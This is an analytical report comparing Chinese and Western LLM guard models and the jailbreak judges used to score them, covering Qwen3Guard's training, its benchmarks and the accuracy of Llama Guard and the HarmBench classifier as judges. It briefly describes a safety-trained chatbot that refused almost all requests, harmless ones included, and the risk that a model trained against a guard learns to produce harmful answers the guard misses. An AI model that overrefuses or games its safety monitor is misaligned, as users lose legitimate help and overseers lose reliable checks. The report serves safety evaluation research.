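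The streaming variant scores about two points lower on average than the generative one. In nearly 86% of test answers without reasoning, its first warning fell in the sentence human annotators had chosen. The team took the idea for its token labels from earlier Qwen research on scoring steps in mathematical reasoning, so this variant took little from Western guard models.

### Western baselines and test sets

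Western tools had a much larger role in evaluating Qwen3Guard than in building it. Its seven baselines were two versions of Meta's Llama Guard, two of Google's ShieldGemma, NVIDIA's NemoGuard, WildGuard from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), and PolyGuard, which a team led by Carnegie Mellon University built on a Qwen model. The Qwen team did not include ShieldLM or any other Chinese baseline.

For its English tests, the team largely followed the setup of the WildGuard paper. All seven datasets of English prompts were Western, including HarmBench, ToxicChat and two versions of Aegis. Four of the seven datasets of English answers were also Western. The other three were BeaverTails and SafeRLHF from Peking University, and a set of reasoning traces that Alibaba made from BeaverTails prompts.

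The team made even most of its Chinese tests from English ones, translating ToxicChat, XSTest, BeaverTails and WildGuard's test set with Alibaba's translation model. It added only one dataset of its own, on politically sensitive topics. For other languages, it used Microsoft's RTP-LX and the PolyGuard test sets.

The published averages make Qwen3Guard look stronger than a single installation would be. For each dataset, the team counted whichever mode scored higher, strict or loose. Recalculating the averages with one mode throughout gives a different picture:

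| Guard model | Average F1, English prompts | Average F1, English answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B, better mode for each dataset | 90.0 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, always strict | 86.2 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, always loose | 86.3 | 82.4 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen-7B | 87.0 | 74.0 |
| WildGuard-7B | 85.8 | 79.9 |
| NemoGuard-8B | 82.9 | 78.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 79.4 | 70.7 |

With a fixed mode, Qwen3Guard is slightly behind PolyGuard and almost level with WildGuard on prompts, but it still leads on answers. The team's method is defensible for users who know in advance which definition of harm applies, since they can choose the right mode, but the American baselines had only one mode.

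### Training Qwen3-4B with American prompts

The clearest Western contribution to training appears in a separate experiment, in which the team used Qwen3Guard to make a small chatbot, Qwen3-4B, safer. They used reinforcement learning, in which a formula gives each of the chatbot's answers a reward and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. The team called the resulting model Qwen3-4B-SafeRL.

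The prompts came from the plainly harmful and adversarial parts of WildJailbreak's training set. Qwen3-4B wrote eight answers to each. The team discarded a prompt if all eight answers were safe or all eight were unsafe, because training relies on differences between the answers. This left about 6,700 samples for non-thinking mode, in which the model answers directly, and 13,700 for thinking mode, in which it reasons first.

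The team tried two rewards. The guard-only reward is simple:

- *r* = 1 if Qwen3Guard labels both the reasoning and the answer "safe"
- *r* = 0 otherwise

A "controversial" label also earns 0. Since the formula ignores helpfulness, a chatbot can earn the full reward by refusing every request.

The hybrid reward adds a score for helpfulness, *h*, from a second model:

- *r* = min(−10, *h*) if the reasoning or the answer is unsafe
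- *r* = min(−5, *h*) if the answer is a refusal
- *r* = *h* otherwise

"Min" means the smaller of the two numbers. For example, an answer with a helpfulness score of 3 from the second model earns 3 if it is safe and not a refusal, −5 if it is a refusal and −10 if it is unsafe. The chatbot scores highest with a safe, helpful answer, but a refusal still usually scores higher than an unsafe answer.

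The helpfulness scores came from WorldPM-HelpSteer2, which was trained partly on American data. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Alibaba and Fudan University first trained Qwen models on about 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, treating the answer with more net votes in each pair as the better one. The models learned to score answers so that the probability of people preferring answer A to answer B was sigmoid(*h*<sub>A</sub> − *h*<sub>B</sub>), where *h* is an answer's score and the sigmoid function converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1.

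The researchers then fine-tuned the model on smaller sets of human preferences, including about 7,000 comparisons from HelpSteer2, which NVIDIA published in 2024. HelpSteer2 was a tiny share of the data, but it was used last and so adjusted the scores directly. Its ratings measure general helpfulness, so it isn't a safety tool in the strict sense, and it had no documented role in training Qwen3Guard itself.

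The team tested the chatbot, Qwen3-4B, on WildJailbreak's evaluation set, which has 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones. WildGuard and a large Alibaba model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct-2507, judged the answers. The team didn't use Qwen3Guard as a judge because training had rewarded the chatbot for answers that Qwen3Guard rated safe, so the chatbot could have learned to give harmful answers that Qwen3Guard failed to detect. WildGuard also counted refusals.

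The table gives results in non-thinking mode as percentages. Arena-Hard measures how often a model's answers to open-ended questions beat those of a reference model, AIME consists of mathematics problems, and GPQA tests scientific knowledge.

| Model | Safe, according to the Qwen judge | Safe, according to WildGuard | Refused | Arena-Hard | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 47.5 | 64.7 | 12.9 | 9.5 | 19.1 | 41.7 |
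| With guard-only reward | 99.7 | 100.0 | 96.6 | 8.5 | 19.5 | 42.0 |
| With hybrid reward | 86.5 | 98.1 | 5.3 | 10.7 | 18.2 | 40.8 |

The model trained with the guard-only reward had a nearly perfect safety score but was almost useless as a chatbot. If the refusal rate covers all 2,210 test prompts, the model answered only about 75 of them, so it must have refused at least 135 of the 210 harmless prompts.

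With the hybrid reward, the chatbot refused less often than before training and still became much safer. It learned to give harmless answers to harmful requests. In one example, a user asks how to make a grandmother's fall down the stairs look accidental, supposedly for a thriller. The original model describes a rigged step and planted evidence, while the retrained model gives advice on motives, misdirection and the emotional consequences for the characters.

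The size of the improvement depends on the judge. With WildGuard as the judge, the share of unsafe answers fell from 35.3% to 1.9%, a reduction of about 95%. With the Qwen judge, it fell from 52.5% to 13.5%, a reduction of about 74%. The team's written summary of the results gives only WildGuard's figures.

Neither judge was fully independent. WildGuard came from outside Alibaba, but six researchers worked on both WildGuard and WildJailbreak, so the judge and the test prompts probably reflect similar ideas of harm. The Qwen judge was a later version of a model that had helped label Qwen3Guard's training data, so its ratings might have been biased towards the retrained chatbot, but it rated the chatbot more harshly than WildGuard did.

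Results in thinking mode were similar. With the hybrid reward, the safety rate rose from 59.0 to 97.4 as measured by WildGuard, and from 43.8 to 83.4 as measured by the Qwen judge. However, ability declined more, with the GPQA score falling from 55.9 to 51.2.

Alibaba also used WildGuard to grade an experiment with the streaming variant of Qwen3Guard. When Qwen3Guard flagged an answer in progress, the system deleted the latest text and had Qwen3-4B regenerate it. In non-thinking mode, this raised Qwen3-4B's safety rate, as graded by WildGuard, from 64.7 to 95.7 without retraining. Users waited for about 70 extra tokens on average.

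The next table sorts the Western ingredients in all of this work by level of uptake.

| Western ingredient | What Alibaba did with it | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, ShieldGemma, NemoGuard, PolyGuard | Used them as baselines for Qwen3Guard | Compared with |
| WildGuard | Used it as a baseline, then as a judge of Qwen3-4B's safety and refusals | Compared with, tested with |
| HarmBench, ToxicChat, Aegis, XSTest and other test sets | Measured Qwen3Guard's accuracy | Tested with |
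| WildJailbreak, evaluation set | Tested Qwen3-4B before and after training | Tested with |
| WildJailbreak, training set | Supplied the prompts for Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | Trained with |
| HelpSteer2 | Fine-tuned the model that scored helpfulness | Trained with, indirectly |

None of these ingredients reached the "deployed" level. The two that reached "trained with" contributed to Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, and Alibaba could have removed both without changing Qwen3Guard.

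### Alibaba's political test

Western guard models could not have replaced Qwen3Guard in China, because they missed most of the political content that Alibaba wanted to catch. The Qwen3Guard team's political dataset contains 1,412 prompts, 862 of which count as harmful. The table compares F1 scores on these prompts with those on the Chinese translation of WildGuard's test set.

| Guard model | WildGuard's test set in Chinese | Political prompts |
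|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 70.3 | 19.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 65.6 | 18.9 |
| WildGuard-7B | 82.0 | 17.8 |
| ShieldGemma-27B | 50.6 | 15.3 |
| NemoGuard-8B | 60.7 | 5.7 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen-7B | 87.2 | 48.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | 88.0 | 88.6 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, loose | 84.8 | 72.3 |

Language explains little of the gap. WildGuard scored 82.0 on ordinary harmful prompts in Chinese but only 17.8 on political ones.

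Llama Guard 3's F1 score of 19.8 means it let through almost nine in ten of the harmful political prompts. If every prompt it flagged was harmful, it found about 95 of the 862 harmful prompts. If it did no better than flagging at random, it found about 102. Flagging every prompt would give a precision of 862 ÷ 1,412 = 0.61 and a recall of 1, for an F1 score of 75.8.

Qwen3Guard beat this simple program in strict mode but not in loose mode, which treats "controversial" prompts as safe. The model evidently labeled many of the harmful political prompts "controversial". An operator who wants to block them would have to use strict mode, which also blocks more borderline content on other subjects.

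The gap probably reflects different definitions of harm. Meta's categories for Llama Guard 3 include false claims about how elections work, but no general category for political content. Alibaba's policy includes one, defined as deliberate falsehoods about government actions, historical events or public figures. Alibaba wrote that definition, trained its model on it and then created the test. The dataset is internal, so outsiders can't check whether the test prompts fit the definition or also include accurate statements that the authorities dislike.

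PolyGuard scored 48.3, far above the other American guard models. Its Qwen base may have given it more knowledge of Chinese politics, but its training data also differed from theirs, so the cause is uncertain.

Meta publishes Llama Guard's weights, so a Chinese company could fine-tune it on political examples. Alibaba had little reason to, because it already had Qwen3 models of several sizes. Chinese rules on political content therefore limit the use of Western guard models in finished products more than their use as baselines or judges.

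### What other Chinese guard models inherited

Three other guard models help show which of Alibaba's choices were typical. The oldest is ShieldLM. *YuFeng-XGuard* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from a separate Alibaba group, describes a model that can explain its decisions. *SingGuard* (2026), from Ant Group, the Alibaba affiliate behind the payment service Alipay, presents a model that checks images as well as text.

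| | ShieldLM (2024) | Qwen3Guard (2025) | YuFeng-XGuard (January 2026) | SingGuard (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of harm | Its own, with six types | Its own, with nine categories | S-Eval, a Chinese benchmark | Its own, with more than 80 types |
| Main source of labels | Human annotators | Qwen models | Qwen and DeepSeek models | Qwen, Kimi and GLM models |
| Named Western material in training | Explanations by GPT-4 | None | Answers by OpenAI's GPT-OSS | Images from UnsafeBench |
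| Western baselines | Llama Guard 1 and 2 | Seven guard models | Llama Guard, WildGuard and others | Llama Guard, WildGuard and others |

ShieldLM depended partly on an American model, GPT-4, which wrote the explanations in its training data, while people labelled the answers. When Zhang and colleagues left the explanations out, accuracy on their own test fell from 89.3% to 85.6%. With Qwen, a Chinese base model, ShieldLM averaged 81.6% across four tests, slightly higher than the 79.8% it averaged with Meta's Llama 3.

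By 2026, Chinese models had replaced GPT-4 for labeling data. For YuFeng-XGuard, one large model wrote the labels and explanations, and a stronger one checked them. The developers give Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1 as examples. For SingGuard, Ant accepted an automatic label only when models from different Chinese companies agreed.

The newer teams also relabelled the public data they used. Lin and colleagues combined training data from many public safety benchmarks but named only a few of them. When they relabelled all of it using S-Eval's categories, some samples changed from safe to unsafe or the reverse. They removed some of these samples, about 10% of the data. Ant kept an existing label only if a model confirmed it under Ant's own definitions. Both teams therefore reused other people's prompts and images more readily than those people's judgements about harm.

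Ant trained SingGuard on UnsafeBench, a set of labelled images from researchers at CISPA, a German research centre. Ant also tested SingGuard on UnsafeBench but kept the official test images out of the training data.

The main American contribution to YuFeng-XGuard was GPT-OSS, a family of general-purpose models that anyone can download. Many of the public datasets its developers used contained prompts without answers, so they generated answers for the training data with GPT-OSS, Qwen and DeepSeek models. To get more harmful answers, they also used versions of the models with the safety training removed.

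The definitions of harm differ even among the Chinese guard models. SingGuard has a political category with five subcategories, while YuFeng-XGuard's default list has none, although it covers incitement to riots and illegal assemblies. Lin and colleagues chose S-Eval because they wanted an established, open standard rather than a new one. However, five of YuFeng-XGuard's nine core contributors had also worked on S-Eval, so it was not an outside standard.

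An operator can change YuFeng-XGuard's rules by adding written instructions, for example to ban the sale of certain goods on a shopping site. Lin and colleagues describe this feature as an extension of earlier work, including Google's ShieldGemma and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-SafeGuard. They also credit Llama Guard with showing that an LLM could be trained as a safety classifier. The four levels of uptake do not cover this kind of borrowing, because a team can adopt an idea without downloading anything. A Chinese model, ShieldLM, already accepted custom rules several months before Google published ShieldGemma.

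Some teams in China relabel Western data, but Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) kept the original labels when they trained the guard model in *GuardReasoner-Omni*, which covers text, images, video and audio. The team came from Tsinghua University, two other Chinese universities and the National University of Singapore. Three of its four text sources were American: NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0, ToxicChat and the WildGuard training data. The fourth was BeaverTails. The researchers asked a Qwen model to write reasoning that led to the existing labels.

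The different aims of companies and universities probably explain this contrast. A company needs a guard model that enforces its own policy, so foreign labels can be a problem. University researchers usually want high scores on public benchmarks, and training on labels from the same sources as those benchmarks helps.

Western guard models have also become less competitive. In 2025, all of Qwen3Guard's baselines were American. In Ant's 2026 tests on text prompts, SingGuard-8B averaged 87.4, and the next-best model was also Chinese, YuFeng-XGuard at 86.7. Qwen3Guard-8B scored 84.9 in strict mode, while the American models WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 scored 82.7 and 77.0.

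These are developers' scores for their own products, but an outside comparison points in the same direction. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (*HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, 2026) tested 35 guard models, including their own Russian-language one. YuFeng-XGuard-8B came first overall and SingGuard-2B second. On prompts from NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0, Qwen3Guard-8B scored 86, YuFeng-XGuard-8B 85 and SingGuard-2B 84, compared with 76 for Llama Guard 3 and 71 for Llama Guard 4. An NVIDIA guard model scored 87, but part of its training data came from Aegis 2.0 and overlapped with the test.

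## Why do Chinese jailbreak studies use Llama Guard and HarmBench classifiers as judges?

Chinese researchers can use Llama Guard or the HarmBench classifier as a judge for free, run it on their own computers, and keep it the same from one experiment to the next. But the available counts do not show that most Chinese jailbreak studies use either one. Both judges also make enough mistakes to change a study's results substantially.

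### How the two judges work

The HarmBench classifier checks whether a chatbot did the specific harmful thing the tester wanted. It takes a short description of that behaviour and the chatbot's answer, and returns yes or no.

Mazeika and colleagues trained the classifier to imitate GPT-4. They first had people label 600 chatbot answers, and adjusted GPT-4's instructions until its verdicts closely matched the human ones. They then repeated these steps 15 times:

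1. Collect 10,000 to 15,000 answers from a pool of 10 to 20 chat models.
2. Have GPT-4 and the current classifier judge the answers.
3. Add the answers on which they disagree to the training set.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of Llama 2 13B on the whole training set.

Under HarmBench's rules, an answer can count as a successful attack even if it includes warnings, but not if it only discusses the topic or if its harmful text is unrelated to the request. A separate program checks answers to requests for copyrighted text by comparing them with digital fingerprints of the original.

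Llama Guard applies a broader test by checking whether the text falls under any hazard on a list. Meta's 2023 paper *Llama Guard* describes the first version's input as an instruction to check either the user or the chatbot, a numbered list of hazards, the conversation and the required output format. The model returns either "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the numbers of the hazards involved. In Meta's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is safe, but the answer is unsafe because it falls under "criminal planning".

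Llama Guard's verdict depends on which hazards are on its list. In some training examples, Meta removed the relevant hazard from the list and changed the label to "safe", so that the model would learn to ignore unlisted hazards. The tiger answer should therefore pass if a researcher deleted "criminal planning". The original list has six hazards: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. It omits misinformation, which is one of HarmBench's seven categories. A chatbot that writes propaganda on request could therefore fail under the HarmBench classifier but pass under the first Llama Guard.

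Llama Guard can also count a failed attack as a success, because an answer may be harmful without doing what the tester asked. Mazeika and colleagues gave several judges harmful answers to other requests, which should not count as successes. The HarmBench classifier judged 93.4% of them correctly, compared with 72.8% for Llama Guard.

### How common is the practice?

The most useful count of which judges studies use comes from *JailbreakEval* (Ran, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which reviewed nearly 90 jailbreak papers from all countries that appeared between May 2023 and April 2024. The team came from Tsinghua University and the Guangzhou campus of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST). The table counts the papers the review lists under each method, and some papers used more than one.

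| Method of judging | Papers |
|---|---|
| Commercial chat models, such as GPT-4 | 37 |
| Searching answers for set phrases | 25 |
| Human annotators | 22 |
| Open text classifiers | 11 |
| Open chat models, including Llama Guard | 8 |
| Commercial moderation services | 3 |

Only six of these papers, about 7%, used Llama Guard. The one paper listed for the HarmBench classifier was the HarmBench paper itself, published two months before the review period ended. *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) later reviewed 37 prominent jailbreak studies published since 2022 and found that most relied on keyword searches instead.

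Neither review separates Chinese papers from the rest, so the next table lists a small sample of six publications from 2025 in which an organisation in mainland China or Hong Kong scored chatbot answers for safety and named its judge. In one of them, *RealSafe-R1*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) retrained small DeepSeek-R1 models to refuse harmful requests. They used StrongREJECT, an American benchmark whose judge scores each answer from 0 to 1.

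| Publication | Institutions | Main judge |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, *AISafetyLab* | Tsinghua, Beihang | Llama Guard 3 |
| Huang and colleagues, *GuidedBench* | HKUST, Lingnan University (Hong Kong) | DeepSeek-V3 with a checklist |
| Zhang and colleagues, *RealSafe-R1* | Tsinghua, RealAI, Shanghai Jiao Tong, Beihang | StrongREJECT |
| DeepSeek's R1 report | DeepSeek | GPT-4o |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2 report | Moonshot AI | A human reviewer |
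| Alibaba's Qwen3Guard report | Alibaba | WildGuard and a Qwen model |

One of the six studies used Llama Guard, and none used the HarmBench classifier. This is a convenience sample, half of it from companies and none of it from 2026, so it can't show how common either judge is in Chinese research as a whole. It shows that Chinese teams use several kinds of judge, including Llama Guard, but not that Llama Guard is standard.

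### The judges in AISafetyLab

AISafetyLab's seven scorers, which include both American judges, are of three types:

- Two scorers look for patterns. One searches for phrases that usually signal a refusal, and the other checks whether the answer begins with the words that the attacker wanted.
- Four scorers run fine-tuned models: the HarmBench classifier, Llama Guard 3, the Chinese ShieldLM, and a smaller text classifier that users can replace with their own.
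- One scorer sends the answer to a general-purpose chat model with one of four sets of judging instructions.

All seven judges take a request and an answer and return a verdict in the same way, so a researcher can switch judges without rewriting the experiment. An additional scorer measures how often a chatbot refuses harmless requests.

Zhang and colleagues do not explain why they chose Llama Guard 3 for their own experiments or show how the other six scorers would have rated the same answers. They do warn that Llama Guard classified many failed attacks as successes. The success rate of one attack stayed at 40% or more under two of the defences, but the answers were often fictional stories or repetitions of the question, without precise harmful information.

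### The reasons researchers give

Cost is the simplest reason to use an automatic judge. Ran and colleagues cite a study that paid its human annotators $27.50 an hour, and a large experiment can produce thousands of answers to judge. Commercial chat models are cheaper than people, but their providers charge for every answer. Llama Guard and the HarmBench classifier have no such fee, although researchers need suitable hardware to run them. Meta built the first Llama Guard on the smallest Llama 2 model partly to keep running costs down.

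Reproducibility is a stronger reason to prefer a downloaded judge. A company can change or withdraw a commercial model, and then nobody can repeat the original measurement. Mazeika and colleagues gave this as a reason for training their own classifier. *Characterizing and Evaluating the Reliability of LLMs against Jailbreak Attacks* (2024) raises the same objection to GPT-4, even though GPT-4 missed the fewest successful attacks of the six judges the paper compared.

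Commercial models may also refuse to judge harmful text. Huang and colleagues avoided models with strict safety filters because refusals would have left gaps in their data. Commercial models can be hard to access from mainland China, though DeepSeek still used GPT-4o.

Results are harder to compare, partly because benchmarks sometimes change judges. Ran and colleagues recorded Llama Guard as the standard judge of JailbreakBench, but *JailbreakBench* (2024) reports choosing Llama-3-70B, a general-purpose model from Meta, after a comparison on 200 prompts and answers. The benchmark probably changed judges between versions of its paper.

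### The same answers under different judges

Ran and colleagues tested 20 judges on the same 1,000 answers from JAILJUDGE, a dataset with human labels. They published each judge's precision and recall, which are enough to work out the attack success rate it would report. The number of harmful answers that a judge correctly flags equals all its flagged answers times precision. It also equals all the truly harmful answers times recall. Therefore:

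reported success rate = true success rate × recall ÷ precision

The published figures imply that about 310 of the 1,000 answers were harmful. If a single chatbot had written them all, the true success rate would be about 31%. Four of the judges would have reported the following rates:

| Judge | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.73 | 12% |
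| OpenAI chat model with judging instructions | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 25% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 37% |
| Search for refusal phrases | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.53 | 55% |

For Llama Guard 1, the calculation is 0.31 × 0.29 ÷ 0.73 = 0.12. For Llama Guard 3, it is 0.31 × 0.81 ÷ 0.67 = 0.37. A team that replaced the first version with the third would report about three times as many successful attacks for the same answers, so "judged by Llama Guard" is too vague a description of a method unless it includes the version.

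A judge's accuracy is also a poor guide to whether it overcounts or undercounts harmful answers. Llama Guard 1 and the phrase search are almost equally accurate, but the attack success rates they produce differ by 43 points because Llama Guard 1 misses most of the harmful answers, while the phrase search flags many harmless ones.

The errors also change with the data, so researchers cannot correct for them with a single fixed adjustment. Ran and colleagues also used Safe-RLHF, a dataset from Peking University in which about 58% of the sampled answers were harmful. On these answers, the same calculation gives 34% for Llama Guard 1 and 31% for Llama Guard 3. The two figures are close, but both are little more than half of the true rate.

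### How accurate are the judges?

The HarmBench classifier did best in its developers' own test, agreeing with human labels on 93.2% of the answers, compared with 88.4% for GPT-4 and 66.9% for Llama Guard. That result is probably optimistic, because Mazeika and colleagues had used the same 600 answers to adjust GPT-4's instructions and then used GPT-4 to train the classifier. In the JailbreakBench comparison, the HarmBench classifier agreed with human labels on only 78.3% of answers, and Llama Guard on 72.0%.

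A newer comparison is more favourable to HarmBench. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six judges on two sets of human-labelled answers. On the first set, of 400 answers, the HarmBench classifier was 88.3% accurate, slightly behind StrongREJECT at 89.5%. A newer judge, JADES, led with 92.3%. It splits the harmful request into smaller weighted questions and scores how well the answer deals with each. However, the team behind JADES also created this set of answers, so the judge and the set may reflect the same idea of what counts as a successful jailbreak.

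JADES also led on the second set, with 95.2% accuracy. For comparison, a program that labeled every answer "failed" would have been 78% accurate, because only 73 of the 330 answers were successful jailbreaks.

The most pessimistic study is *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), by researchers in Munich and Montreal. Human labelers agreed with StrongREJECT on only 1,437, or about 22%, of the 6,642 answers it had flagged as harmful. The researchers then tested four judges, including the HarmBench classifier and Llama Guard 3, on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance.

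The error rate of nearly half applies only to difficult answers, because the researchers had left out every answer that StrongREJECT rated safe, including the plain refusals that judges classify most easily. Difficult answers matter a great deal in jailbreak research, because many studies try a request repeatedly and count a success if the judge flags even one answer. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 harmless answers is 1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 92%.

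The Munich and Montreal team corrected for false alarms by multiplying each attack's success rate by the judge's precision. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported rate had the lowest rate after the correction. A full correction would also divide by recall, to account for harmful answers the judge missed. The team could not do this because it had labelled only flagged answers.

Adding more judges does not reliably solve the problem. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the judges were sometimes almost unanimous and still wrong. When Ran and colleagues combined five judges by vote, the group did slightly worse than the best single judge.

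A chatbot's writing style also affects judges' verdicts. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that small changes, such as to an answer's style, could raise the share of harmful answers a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. One chatbot may therefore look safer than another partly because of its style.

### Chinese answers and reasoning traces

The HarmBench classifier is a doubtful choice for judging Chinese answers. HarmBench's rules require an answer to be in English or easy for English speakers to recognise as harmful, such as working malicious code with foreign-language comments. Clear harmful instructions in Chinese might not meet this requirement. Mu's test data are entirely in English, so they cannot show how the classifier handles Chinese.

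The evidence for Llama Guard is better. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), from a Saudi university and the oil company Aramco, tested 18 guard models on 5,000 sets of prompts, reasoning traces and final answers in English and Chinese. The table gives F1 scores for some of the models.

| Guard model | Final answers, English | Final answers, Chinese | Reasoning traces, both languages |
|---|---|---|---|
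| Llama Guard 1 | 34.2 | 36.2 | 24.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 64.7 | 69.5 | 63.1 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 64.0 | 59.9 | 50.7 |
| WildGuard 7B | 68.1 | 74.7 | 59.6 |
| PolyGuard 8B | 82.8 | 88.1 | 82.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 82.1 | 88.0 | 75.7 |
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 85.2 | 88.7 | 84.3 |

Llama Guard 3 did better in Chinese than in English, so language alone does not explain Llama Guard's low scores. Llama Guard 4, the newer version, did worse in Chinese and much worse on reasoning traces. A Chinese team that updated its judge to Llama Guard 4 could therefore get less reliable results.

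The test may favour Chinese guard models. Its harmful prompts came from S-Eval, the Chinese benchmark that also supplied YuFeng-XGuard's definitions of harm. Models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot assigned most of the labels by majority vote. But PolyGuard, an American guard model, scored about as high as the Chinese ones.

A long trace from a reasoning model could use up HarmBench's 512-token limit before the final answer begins. Researchers then have to decide whether to judge the trace, the answer or both, and the choice can affect the attack success rate. In TRACE, for example, some models described a harmful method in their reasoning and then refused the request.

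### Rival judges and Qwen3Guard

StrongREJECT is designed to avoid counting empty answers as successes. It gives refusals a score of zero and rates other answers by how specific and convincing they are. Zhang and colleagues used these scores to show that retraining had made their 32-billion-parameter model safer, as its average score under one attack fell from 0.73 to 0.27. These averages are not success rates, so readers cannot compare them directly with percentages from Llama Guard.

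General-purpose models can judge well when given more detailed instructions. Huang and colleagues wrote a checklist for each harmful question, listing an average of 4.3 pieces of information that a useful answer would contain. A general-purpose model then checked which of them appeared in a response. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the verdicts matched one human expert's on 97.1% of a sample of 700 and another's on 94.9%. The two experts agreed with each other on 93.4%.

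The checklist was especially good at recognising failed attacks. Among answers that merely rephrased the harmful request, it wrongly counted 5% as successes, compared with 64% for HarmBench's method. Huang and colleagues ran all the model-based methods on DeepSeek-V3, so the HarmBench figure comes from its judging instructions rather than its trained classifier.

With the checklist, the best attack scored about 30%, although some attacks had exceeded 90% on earlier benchmarks. The drop is partly due to stricter scoring, since an answer with half the listed information earns half a point, while many other judges would count it as a complete success.

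Chinese classifiers were available as judges before Qwen3Guard. AISafetyLab includes ShieldLM, and Ran and colleagues tested a classifier that Peking University researchers had trained on BeaverTails. The Peking University classifier was 89% accurate on Safe-RLHF, compared with 71% for Llama Guard 3. But Safe-RLHF also came from Peking University, and on JAILJUDGE both classifiers were 82% accurate.

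There is little sign so far that Chinese researchers have switched to Qwen3Guard. None of the six publications in the sample used it as a judge, though five report work from before its release. The sixth is Alibaba's own report, in which the company avoided using Qwen3Guard to judge a chatbot it had trained with the tool. Mu's 2026 comparison of six judges that often appear in recent jailbreak research includes neither Qwen3Guard nor Llama Guard.

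Qwen3Guard's results in TRACE give researchers a reason to consider it as a judge, especially for Chinese answers. However, they would have to report whether they used strict or loose mode and rerun older experiments before comparing results.

Chinese jailbreak studies have shifted more clearly towards using general-purpose Chinese models as judges. Huang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3, and Alibaba used a Qwen model alongside WildGuard. Mu ran five of the six judging methods, including some that American researchers had designed, on a version of Qwen modified to refuse less often.

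## Do Western developers use Chinese guard models?

There is little public evidence that Western developers depend on Chinese guard models, although they compare their own guard models with the Chinese ones and have made the Chinese ones easy to run. In the best-documented case, a French cloud company runs Alibaba's Qwen3Guard on its own servers and offers it to customers. The American companies NVIDIA and Reflection published long technical reports on their 2026 models, and neither company names a Chinese guard model in its account of safety training. American developers of guard models have used Alibaba's general-purpose Qwen models far more than Chinese guard models.

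### Chinese guard models in Western comparisons

American researchers compared their work with a Chinese guard model before Qwen3Guard existed. *PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presented the multilingual guard model that Alibaba later used as a baseline. The team, led from Carnegie Mellon University, used MD-Judge from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory as one of its baselines. The table shows F1 scores on three public tests.

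| Test | MD-Judge | Llama Guard 3 | PolyGuard (Qwen version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation, English | 79.9 | 78.7 | 74.4 |
| OpenAI moderation, multilingual | 61.5 | 74.0 | 69.5 |
| RTP-LX, English | 85.3 | 48.5 | 91.3 |
| RTP-LX, multilingual | 38.6 | 44.9 | 83.2 |
| MultiJail, English | 91.2 | 79.9 | 93.9 |
| MultiJail, multilingual | 38.5 | 78.1 | 86.4 |

MD-Judge beat Llama Guard 3 on all three English tests but lost on all three multilingual ones. An American company with English-speaking users therefore had some reason to consider MD-Judge in 2025, but a team building a tool for 17 languages could learn little from it.

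The AI testing company Artificial Analysis included Qwen3Guard in a newer comparison it ran with NVIDIA, *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*. The comparison covers 15 models, counting each model once even if it was tested in several modes. Fourteen are American, including four from NVIDIA, and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard is the only Chinese one.

Each model labelled the same 7,232 prompts as safe or unsafe. Of these, 5,083 came from ToxicChat, 1,699 from WildGuard's test set and 450 from XSTest. A model's main score is the unweighted average of its F1 scores on the three datasets, so one XSTest prompt counts about as much as 11 ToxicChat prompts. Because a guard model delays every request it checks, Artificial Analysis also timed the models on 450 of the prompts, sending one at a time.

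This design leaves out some of what developers would want to know about Qwen3Guard. The models judged only prompts, while Qwen3Guard's clearest lead over American models in Alibaba's tests was in judging answers. The prompts were all in English, so the test did not measure performance in other languages. Artificial Analysis also does not explain whether it counted "controversial" verdicts as safe or unsafe, a choice that can change Qwen3Guard's F1 score by more than ten points on some datasets.

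The comparison shows that Artificial Analysis considered Qwen3Guard a serious competitor to American guard models. This is uptake at the "compared with" level, and no NVIDIA product depends on the result.

Several other comparisons that include Qwen3Guard come from outside the West. Wu and colleagues work in Saudi Arabia, and Zhu and colleagues work in China and Singapore. Their papers are not evidence of Western uptake, although a Western company could use the results to choose a guard model.

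### Support in Western software

Mozilla.ai's library, any-guardrail, lets programmers run many guard models through one interface. Its page *Qwen3Guard* lists versions with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The default is the smallest version in strict mode. The library also supports Llama Guard and, according to its page *Nemotron Content Safety*, one of NVIDIA's guard models, so its support for Qwen3Guard doesn't show that Mozilla.ai prefers the Chinese model.

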